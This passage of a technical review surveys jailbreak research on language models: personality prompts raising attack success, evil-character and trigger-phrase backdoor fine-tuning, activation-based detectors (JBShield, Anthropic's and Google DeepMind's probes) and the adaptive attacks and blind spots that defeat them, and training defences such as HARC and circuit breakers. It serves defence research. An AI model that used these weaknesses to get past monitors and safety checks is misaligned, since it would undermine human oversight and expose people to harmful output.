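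Both studies edited activations, which might produce states that a prompt would not. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested traits through prompts instead in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests without a system prompt, then reused them with system prompts describing each of the Big Five personality traits. They tested three attacks on seven models from 2023 and 2024. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. Without an attack, the models gave no harmful answers under any personality.

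The largest increase was in Llama 2 7B, where a description of a conscientious character raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. The same description raised PAIR's success rate by only 4 points and had no effect on AutoDAN's. No trait was consistently safe or unsafe, which is another reason not to infer a vector's effect from its trait's name.

Park and colleagues also tested ten paraphrases of each description in one attack on Llama 2 13B. The five traits kept the same order from most to least harmful, so the meaning of a description seems to matter. But for every trait, the average success rate was higher with the paraphrases than with the original wording. With no personality prompt, the attack succeeded 14% of the time. The original description of agreeableness lowered this to 6%, while the paraphrases raised it to an average of 18.4%, so whether the trait appeared to protect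 or weaken the model depended on the wording.

To link these changes to activations, the researchers trained a probe on the last prompt token to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Across the six conditions, the average projection onto the probe's direction correlated with the success rate at 0.94. A strong correlation is unsurprising because the probe was trained on outcomes from those same conditions. The correlation fell to 0.61 on a separate set of role prompts that users had shared online. Park and colleagues call the direction refusal-related but do not claim that it causes the differences in success.

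### Reading traits while a jailbreak is under way

Researchers can also use a trait vector to measure how strongly a model expresses a trait, by projecting the model's activations onto the vector without changing them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed this use in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), they tracked traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and harmful intent while a model was running, predicted how fine-tuning would shift these traits, and flagged training data likely to cause unwanted shifts.

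A jailbreak may succeed without obviously changing any of the traits those readings measure, especially if it assigns no persona, as with some of Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts. A monitor might also detect what a prompt asks for without predicting what the model will do. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested trait readings on system prompts written to express a trait at five levels, and the readings rose roughly in line with the level. So a vector can register how strongly a prompt calls for a trait, but this result doesn't show that its readings would separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

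A large test on jailbreak prompts has the same limitation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a sparse-autoencoder feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the model answer like a comically evil character, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. They measured its peak activation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected online and 15,000 ordinary instructions. A second model labelled the jailbreaks that gave the assistant a detailed, transgressive persona.

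The feature was more active on a randomly chosen one of these persona jailbreaks than on a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and more active than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. The test did not measure whether GPT-4o complied with any of the prompts. A monitor based on the feature could miss other jailbreaks, such as those that present a request as historical research, because the feature was less active on them. It might also miss respectable professional personas, because the labels covered only transgressive ones.

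Trait readings can also change for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. In *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, the topic of conversation explained 53% to 64% of the variation in trait readings when users had no assigned personality. Creative writing and politics, for example, were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold could therefore raise false alarms when the topic changes.

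*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits while models played different personas. It reports that the vectors changed with the persona, and that these changes corresponded to differences in how well probes worked. A vector taken from the default assistant could therefore be least reliable once a roleplay jailbreak has moved the model away from that character. Monitors also need to be tested when nothing has changed, to measure how often they raise false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found no such test reported for any of the internal monitors it reviews, including persona vectors.

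### The evil vector in models trained to be evil

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on jailbreak success in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, on answers that an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character might give to ordinary questions about health, careers or car maintenance. They then used 100 harmful instructions to test jailbreaks whose framing matched the character, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer contained usable harmful content.

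Matching jailbreaks succeeded on 76% of the instructions in the evil version of Llama and 81% in the evil version of Qwen. For the other two characters, the rates were between 45% and 81%. The same prompts succeeded on at most 1% in the original models.

Su and colleagues next built an evil vector using Chen and colleagues' method and projected the average activations of Qwen's answers onto it. In the evil version, answers to successful matching jailbreaks had much higher projections than answers to direct harmful requests that failed, which stayed near the baseline. This fits the idea that the jailbreaks work by activating a character the model has learned.

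However, all the successes used the matching framing and all the failures were direct requests, so the evil framing could have raised the projection whether or not the jailbreak worked. Matching jailbreaks that failed would be a better comparison. Such examples should exist, since about a fifth of matching jailbreaks failed in the evil version of Qwen.

Another problem is that the activations came from the answers, and a harmful answer will probably look more evil than a refusal whatever caused it. The readings may therefore show that a jailbreak has succeeded without helping to explain or predict it. Measuring the projection at the end of the prompt would better separate a cause or early sign of the jailbreak from an effect of the harmful answer.

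The fine-tuning also limits what we can conclude about ordinary jailbreaks, because it had already given these models an evil character, and the jailbreaks hardly ever worked without that character. The experiment therefore doesn't show that roleplay activates an evil direction in a normal chat model. Su and colleagues themselves describe the evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

### When an audit finds no evil vector

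Monitoring a trait requires a vector for it, and the standard recipe for making one requires the model to display the trait. Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem when they audited Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for 53 traits. They scored how strongly the models expressed each trait, from 0 to 100, with and without steering. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained little from it, "steerable" if it started lower and rose by at least 10 points with steering, and "intractable" if steering had little effect or the recipe produced no usable vector.

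The recipe failed to produce a trait vector for evil in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write examples when its system prompt contained the word "evil", which left nothing to contrast with the ordinary answers. In Qwen3 8B, none of the 19 general traits, including evil, was intractable.

Zeng and colleagues later recovered an evil direction in gpt-oss-20b by other means, and adding it made the unmodified model express the trait. The results above therefore don't show that only Qwen has such a direction. Some steered answers still ended in refusal after the model's written reasoning turned back towards its safety policy. The study included no random vectors for comparison, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers, so it is uncertain how specific the recovered direction is to evil.

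An audit should separately report two findings that are both called "intractable". A model may produce many examples of a trait that yield a vector with little effect, which is some evidence against a useful direction for the trait. If the model instead refuses to produce examples, the audit is a measure of refusal and provides almost no evidence about the direction. A direction may still exist in that case, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced vectors for four traits, including evil, through pretraining, before any chat training.

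This failure is most likely for the traits that safety training suppresses, which are also the traits an audit most needs to cover. The same selection can affect large collections of vectors. When Lu and colleagues mapped traits, they kept a trait only if enough pairs of contrasting prompts changed its score by at least 50 points out of 100. This filter is a sensible way to get clean vectors, but it would also exclude a trait that a model consistently refused to show.

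Zeng and colleagues also propose an audit that takes less compute and predicts a trait's category from 20 to 40 unsteered answers. It agreed with the full procedure on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss-20b comparison omits the evil trait because the full procedure had no result for it. The overall agreement therefore does not show whether the audit is reliable for evil in that model, the case in which false reassurance would matter most.

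An audit with a working evil vector can still miss a harmful character if its prompts lack the phrase that triggers it. Su and colleagues trained other versions of their models to show a harmful character only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, these models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests, and in the evil version of Qwen the projection onto the evil vector stayed near the baseline. With the phrase and a matching jailbreak, the evil versions gave harmful answers to 89% of requests in Llama and 95% in Qwen.

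## Detecting jailbreaks from activations

A monitor built on a character trait can miss jailbreaks that don't express the trait. Most activation-based detectors look for harmful content or refusal instead, as Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard does. These detectors often do well on existing jailbreaks, but attackers who know about the detector are a harder test.

### JBShield's two directions

In *JBShield* (2025), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues built a detector that flags a prompt only if it contains two signals, one for harmful content and one for a type of jailbreak. They tested it on five models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

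To find the first direction, they pair harmful and harmless prompts at random, subtract their activations at the last token, and take the direction that accounts for most of these differences. If the differences mostly point the same way, this direction is close to a difference in means. The second direction comes from pairs of jailbreak prompts and plain harmful requests. It therefore resembles Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors, except that the two prompts in a pair need not contain the same request.

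For each direction, Zhang and colleagues choose the layer where the two groups have the lowest average cosine similarity, because they expect the groups to be easiest to separate there. This is a rough guide, since random pairs also differ in topic and a low similarity may just mean that activations at that layer vary a lot.

A new prompt $x$ then gets two scores:

$$s_{\text{harm}} = \cos\big(h(x) - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}},\; v_{\text{harm}}\big), \qquad s_{\text{jb}} = \cos\big(h'(x) - \bar{h}'_{\text{harmful}},\; v_{\text{jb}}\big)$$

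Here $h$ and $h'$ are the prompt's activations at the two chosen layers, and each $\bar{h}$ is the average for a reference group. The first score is high if the prompt differs from the average harmless prompt in the way harmful prompts do. The second is high if the prompt differs from the average harmful request in the way jailbreaks do. JBShield flags the prompt if both scores reach their thresholds, which the researchers set on the calibration examples to best separate the groups. A plain harmful request should reach only the first threshold, so JBShield leaves the model to refuse it.

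When JBShield flags a prompt, it adds the harm direction at one layer and subtracts the jailbreak direction at the other. The size of each edit is the gap between the two groups' average projections. For example, if harmful requests project to 4 on average and harmless ones to 1, JBShield adds 3 units. The edits are meant to make the model write its own safe answer instead of returning a fixed refusal.

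With 30 calibration prompts of each kind, average detection accuracy over nine attacks was 0.95, and the intervention cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Fewer prompts were not enough to detect some attacks reliably. In Mistral 7B, for example, accuracy on PAIR rewrites was 0.84 with 30 prompts but only 0.55 with 10, barely better than guessing. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, whose everyday instructions seldom look like jailbreaks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often JBShield would flag harmless roleplay.

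### What the two directions represent

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts but comply because the jailbreak signal overrides it. They interpret each direction by listing the output words that best match it. In Mistral 7B, "caution" and "warning" match the harm direction from plain harmful requests and the directions from optimised suffixes and PAIR rewrites. The evidence is weaker for some other attacks. The best matches for jailbreaks collected online include "understood" and "received", and those for one attack that only hints at the request are mostly unrelated fragments.

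Words such as "caution" and "disclaimer" would also fit a direction for refusal. The activations come from the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal shows up more clearly than harm, so the first direction may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse.

The jailbreak direction for AutoDAN, an attack that often uses roleplay, matches the words "character" and "persona". This is the closest JBShield comes to a persona direction. But the direction comes from contrasting whole jailbreak prompts with plain requests, so it also includes everything else the attack adds.

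### When the attacker knows the detector

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that an attacker who knows how JBShield works can get harmful answers from Llama 3 8B to 47 of 100 requests despite the detector and to 27 despite the intervention. They report 53.4% and 30.7% because they exclude 12 requests for which the attack's search produced no candidate prompt. The attack also worked after they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples.

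Zhang and colleagues had tested JBShield against an adapted attack and reported that it had a 0% success rate. Such a result depends on how strong the attack is, so it can't establish that a detector is robust. HiddenDetect, another activation-based detector, was also vulnerable to an attack designed to evade it. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), its detection rate fell to nearly zero on Llama 2 and Vicuna.

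### Treating a jailbreak as an outlier

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations of the last five tokens at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B, which gives 15 readings per prompt. The detector checks whether the whole pattern is unusual for both harmless and plain harmful prompts, rather than whether refusal is high or low.

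It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a group's average in units of the group's usual spread, adjusted for readings that tend to move together:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{\big(f(x) - \mu\big)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \big(f(x) - \mu\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of 15 readings, $\mu$ is the group's average, and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how closely the readings are related. Suppose there are only two readings, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt that is one standard deviation above on the first and one below on the second has a distance of about 4.5, because the two readings usually rise and fall together. Checking each reading separately would miss the difference between these prompts, since both are one standard deviation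 from average on each reading.

The detector measures a prompt's distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. Derya and Sunar calibrated the detector on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and set the threshold so that 95% of the calibration prompts' distances fall below it. The median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful test prompts, and 7.1 for the optimised attack that had defeated JBShield.

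The new detector caught all 164 prompts from that attack at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%. This is partly because the researchers designed it after studying how these prompts differed from ordinary ones. The table gives the detection accuracy of both detectors, in percent, including on nine attacks that the researchers did not use to design the new detector.

| Attack | JBShield | New detector |
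|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 91 | 96 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 98 | 88 |
| Template with an optimised suffix (SAA) | 100 | 100 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 97 | 72 |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 77 | 58 |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 97 | 100 |
| Indirect clues (Puzzler) | 99 | 100 |
| Translation into Zulu | 99 | 100 |
| Text encoding (Base64) | 97 | 100 |
| Suffix adapted to JBShield | about 0 | 100 |

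The new detector was tested on 50 prompts for each of the nine attacks. Several of the JBShield figures aren't possible with 50 prompts, so they probably come from a different set, and small differences between the columns mean little. JBShield also had an advantage, because it needs examples of each type of attack and, according to Derya and Sunar, assumes that the defender knows which type to expect.

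The new outlier detector performs worst on PAIR and AutoDAN, which produce readable prompts. Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR's natural wording produces activations close to those of harmless prompts. If so, the detector is least useful against the attacks that most resemble ordinary text.

They also attacked the new detector with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that the attacker's goals conflict, because suppressing refusal changes the same readings that must stay normal to avoid detection.

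This is a clear improvement, but it comes from 100 requests and one model. Most searches also reached the 600-step limit, so a longer search might succeed more often. The researchers adapted only suffix attacks to the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector might rewrite the request instead, since the detector already misses 42% of PAIR prompts that nobody adapted to evade it.

A false-positive rate of 5% would also be too high for most products. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 50 ordinary prompts for each jailbreak it caught.

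### Reading a signal and steering with it

JBShield uses its directions both to detect jailbreaks and to change the model's answers. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compares these two uses for prefilled answers. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, starting the reply with an agreeable phrase cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe for harm at the last token of the prompt still flagged every attacked request and no harmless ones.

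The prefilling attack could not have changed this result, because words added to the reply come after the prompt and don't affect its activations. The test therefore measures how well the probe separates ordinary harmful requests (AdvBench) from ordinary harmless ones (Alpaca). Prefilled answers can't affect any classifier that reads only the prompt, but this doesn't protect the classifier against attacks that rewrite the prompt.

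The probe was much less reliable on other data. It gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from AdvBench but 0.49 to unsafe requests from XSTest, and it flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless but alarming questions. Training on a second source of harmful requests raised the average for unsafe XSTest requests to 0.89, but the probe then flagged 64% of the harmless questions.

Steering with the harm signal worked far less well than reading it. The best settings restored the refusal rate on harmful requests to between 71% and 83%, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of benign requests. Smaller edits did not avoid this trade-off, and larger ones made the output incoherent.

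One reason is that a monitor only has to tell the two groups apart, while steering adds the same vector to both. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful requests project to 4 and harmless ones to 1, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. Adding 2.5 to every activation moves the harmless requests to 3.5, so they look harmful too.

The effect of adding the harm direction also depends on which tokens it is added to. In a comparison at one layer and strength, the model refused 58% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones when the direction was added to every token, but 48% and 12% when it was added only to the reply. Editing only the reply doesn't change how the model processes the prompt, which probably explains why it affects benign requests less. Random directions of the same length restored 14% of refusals on average, so part of the effect is general disruption.

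A signal can also be readable at one point but have little influence at the point that determines how the model answers. The study therefore tried a different vector, the difference between the model's average activations early in a refusal and early in a reply produced under attack. Adding it to the first half of the reply restored refusal for 74% of new harmful requests, while refusals of benign requests rose only from 12% to 18%. A random vector of the same length restored no refusals. Selective steering was therefore possible in this model, but the harm direction was poorly suited to it.

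All of these tests were small. The main comparisons used about 100 harmful requests and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Judging by its percentages, the search for steering settings probably used even fewer requests, perhaps a dozen harmful and ten benign, so the 40% to 50% figure could be quite inaccurate. The prefilled answer was also less effective in a 7-billion-parameter model, which still refused 24% of harmful requests.

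JBShield steers the model only after a detector flags a prompt, which would leave most benign requests unaffected. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, however, a fixed refusal to flagged prompts worked just as well.

### Anthropic's two-stage safeguard

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published details of activation probes for deployed models. Each company trained its probes to recognise harmful content in one domain, and neither uses persona directions. This helps with roleplay because a content probe can detect a dangerous request whatever character the model is playing, and should not flag harmless fiction.

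*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer while the model processes the prompt and writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the second classifier's score (45%).

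Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to judge the text as it appears. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar{z}_t$ at token $t$, and weight each token's training error by

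$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

Tokens with high harm scores dominate the training, so it barely penalizes the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless. It heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. Averaging across tokens keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran one large classifier on every conversation.

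The system ran on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged is at most 0.05%. Two earlier versions without a probe flagged slightly less traffic (0.036% and 0.038%), so the probe's main benefit is that it reduces compute.

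Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight. The previous two-stage version had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, a rate that would predict about 1.7 in 198,000. The difference could easily be chance, so these results don't show that the probe made the system more robust. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for that previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

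On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone missed about 1.4%, nearly matching the Haiku classifier. The two made fairly different mistakes, which is why combining them worked better than using either alone. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The recorded attempts were not designed to evade the probe, and the researchers cut conversations to 20,000 tokens, so this test did not cover very long ones.

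A later paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), suggests that determined attackers can still get past Anthropic's safeguards. Its automated attack evaded the company's deployed biology classifier 92% to 100% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using 25 harmful prompts.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) study probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only the user's input, so they would miss harm that appears only in the answer. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work.

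Long prompts caused the worst failure. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request barely changes the average for a prompt with 900,000 tokens of code. Using the highest token score instead avoids this problem but causes more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain one high score. One probe of this kind missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

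The researchers' chosen probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts because training another probe on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table compares the error rates, in percent, of this probe, the simple probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
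|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Misses: attacks in long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Misses: attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
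| Misses: attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

DeepMind's chosen probe fixed most of the failures on long prompts and known jailbreaks, but it was still weak on multi-turn attacks and on narratives. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary coding prompts was 14 times the share of all traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because they concern different domains and DeepMind's comes from a test set rather than live use.

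The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones. One combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap for most settings. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

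The narrative attacks are the closest of these tests to roleplay. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and a second model checked that the new prompt still produced a harmful answer. An attacker model that revised its prompts after feedback did not do significantly better than a single rewrite. Kramár and colleagues still acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

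## Training models to link recognised harm to refusal

A content probe can flag a harmful request that the model would still answer. Another approach is to train the model to refuse whenever it recognises harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues developed a method for this in *HARC* (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling). Unlike activation capping, the method changes the model's weights, so it needs no edits while the model runs.

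### Harm recognition during the answer

The method was motivated by the pattern mentioned earlier. In Llama 3.1 8B, a persona prompt (DAN) suppressed only the refusal signal, PAIR rewriting suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. The signals were measured at the end of the prompt.

Chua and colleagues then looked for the same signals in the answer. They averaged activations over the first 32 answer tokens and computed two more directions, one from harmful answers minus harmless ones and the other from refusals minus harmful answers. Both signals returned strongly while Llama was writing its harmful answer with DAN and PAIR, but only weakly with code disguise. The researchers conclude that a model often recognises harm in its own answer, but too late to switch to a refusal.

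The plots may exaggerate this recovery because they show each attack at the token where its signal peaked. The researchers built the refusal direction by subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so a strong refusal signal during a harmful answer is odd, and the direction may not measure a tendency to refuse.

The pattern is less clear in Qwen2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR succeeded even though both prompt signals stayed moderate to high. PAIR's negative harmfulness reading in Llama is also hard to interpret because it was strongest in the earliest and latest layers, and the earliest layers mostly reflect individual tokens rather than the meaning of a request. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from UltraChat, so the direction may partly measure style.

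### How the training works

Chua and colleagues compute all four directions at each candidate layer, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They look for layers where harmfulness and refusal are separate, but where each has a similar direction in the prompt and the answer. The score for a layer is

$$\big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1-|\cos(v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{harm}}, v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{ref}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{harm}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{ref}})|$$

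If the four similarities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.17. If all four are 0.7, the score is about 0.008. Training starts with the two best layers and expands to four over the first 1,000 steps. In Llama, the four were layers 25 to 28 of 32.

At the chosen layers, a margin loss penalises harmful prompts that produce too little of either signal. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the activation's cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at the last request token, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its similarity with the refusal direction at the template token. With a margin of 0.5, the losses are

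$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

For example, a harmful prompt with a harmfulness similarity of 0.4 and a refusal similarity of 0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, mostly because the refusal signal is weak. The loss reaches zero once both similarities are at least 0.5. A harmless prompt with similarities of 0.1 and −0.2 has a loss of 0.1, all from the harmfulness signal. The same losses apply to the average activation over the first 32 answer tokens.

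These formulas train a model to produce both signals on harmful prompts, but they don't require one signal to cause the other. The model may learn to refuse whenever it detects harm, as intended, but it could also achieve an equally low loss by producing each signal separately from the wording of the request.

Two other terms complete the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{refusal text}} + 10\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

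The refusal-text term trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) preserves ordinary behaviour by penalising differences between the trained and original models' next-token probabilities in harmless answers. The researchers give it the largest weight because fine-tuning easily damages general ability. They train only small added matrices, which have about 1% as many parameters as Llama.

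As training changes the activations, the original directions fit them less well. Every 200 of the 4,000 steps, the researchers therefore compute fresh directions and blend them with the old ones:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{normalise}\big(0.7\, v_{\text{old}} + 0.3\, v_{\text{fresh}}\big)$$

They also score the layers again. After ten updates, the starting direction makes up only about 3% of the blend. Gradual blending keeps a single noisy estimate from abruptly changing the target.

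### Circuit breakers, RepBend and CAST

Earlier methods also used activations to make models safer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that harmful answers break down as the model writes them. For harmful text, they compare the activation $h$ in the original model with the activation $h'$ in the trained one, and minimise

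$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\, \cos(h, h')\big)$$

The loss is zero once the new activation is at right angles to the original. For example, if the original activation is (4, 1), moving it to (−1, 4) is enough. A second loss, $\lVert h - h' \rVert$, keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The rerouted activations need not lead to a refusal, so the model may output gibberish instead.

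Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping its answer whenever a small neural-network probe detected harm. At the same over-refusal rate, the probe cut Llama's attack success over five of the conditions from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. Monitoring alone therefore provided much of the benefit, although nobody had adapted the attacks to the probe.

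RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, pushes activations on harmful text away from their original values without requiring a right angle. Its loss has four terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s \rVert - \alpha \lVert v_u \rVert - \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) + \gamma\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_u$ are the changes in activations on safe and unsafe text. The third term makes the activations on unsafe prompts more alike, to encourage consistent refusals, and the fourth preserves ordinary behaviour.

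CAST (conditional activation steering) needs no training. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a refusal vector $v$ only if the activation is similar enough to a condition vector $c$, which might represent harmful requests:

$$h' = h + f\big(\cos(h,\, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

The function $f$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it (or the reverse in some layers). In the earlier two-dimensional example, with $c$ along the harm axis, the average harmful request scores 0.97 and the average harmless one 0.71, so a threshold of 0.9 separates them. The jailbreak prompt scores only 0.45, so CAST would not add the refusal vector. A jailbreak that suppresses the harm signal can therefore evade both CAST's threshold check and the model's own refusal.

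### How the methods compare

Chua and colleagues tested each method against four attacks (PAIR, persuasive rewriting, DeepInception's nested fiction and code disguise), using 100 prompts per attack. The methods also included plain fine-tuning on refusals and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the safer of two answers.

The main measure is called attack success, but it is an average judge score from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A result of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful, or that every answer scored 2. HARC reduced Llama's score from 0.430 to 0.092, or from about 2.7 to 1.4 on the original scale. Each table cell gives this score, followed by the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

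| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 / 10.9 | 0.632 / 9.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.157 / 23.9 | 0.257 / 33.9 |
| DPO | 0.067 / 48.8 | 0.324 / 16.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 / 11.3 | 0.509 / 5.7 |
| RepBend | 0.078 / 87.8 | 0.019 / 100.0 |
| CAST | 0.355 / 28.3 | 0.589 / 12.6 |
| HARC | 0.092 / 3.5 | 0.133 / 2.6 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 / 10.0 | 0.260 / 5.7 |

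HARC had the best overall balance, and its average score on five ability tests was almost the same as the original model's. On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, refusals rose slightly in Llama (7.4% to 8.1%) and fell in Qwen (9.4% to 4.2%). Circuit breakers came close to HARC's overall balance in Llama but were much further behind in Qwen, where the researchers could not get them to work well even with longer training.

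Chua and colleagues' RepBend results may reflect their re-implementation more than the method itself. They rewrote the code because the original was incompatible with their software, and the formula they give squares distances that the published formula does not. Yousefpour and colleagues report that, in their own tests, RepBend versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B still answered about 84% and 82% of XSTest questions, only slightly fewer than the original models. But they warn that the method can be sensitive to the weights on its loss terms.

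The re-implemented Qwen model may also have seemed overcautious because it was broken. It followed 0.4% of the instructions in one test, while the original model followed 53.6%, and the over-refusal judge was instructed to count off-topic or empty answers as refusals.

The CAST comparison has a similar problem. Chua and colleagues describe extracting a refusal vector but not a condition vector. If they did not use a condition vector, they tested ordinary refusal steering without the conditional step that defines CAST.

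### Which parts of HARC matter

The researchers also trained versions with some loss terms removed and tested them on three of the attacks. With only the refusal-text and KL terms, Llama's average attack score was 0.233. Adding both margin losses lowered it to 0.120, so these losses help beyond ordinary refusal training.

Using them on both the prompt and the answer had less benefit. In Llama, the prompt loss alone matched the full method's score of 0.120, and the answer loss alone scored slightly better, at 0.113. In Qwen, the prompt loss alone scored 0.147, better than the full method's 0.173. The full method refused the fewest XSTest questions, but in Llama it refused only about one fewer than the prompt loss alone.

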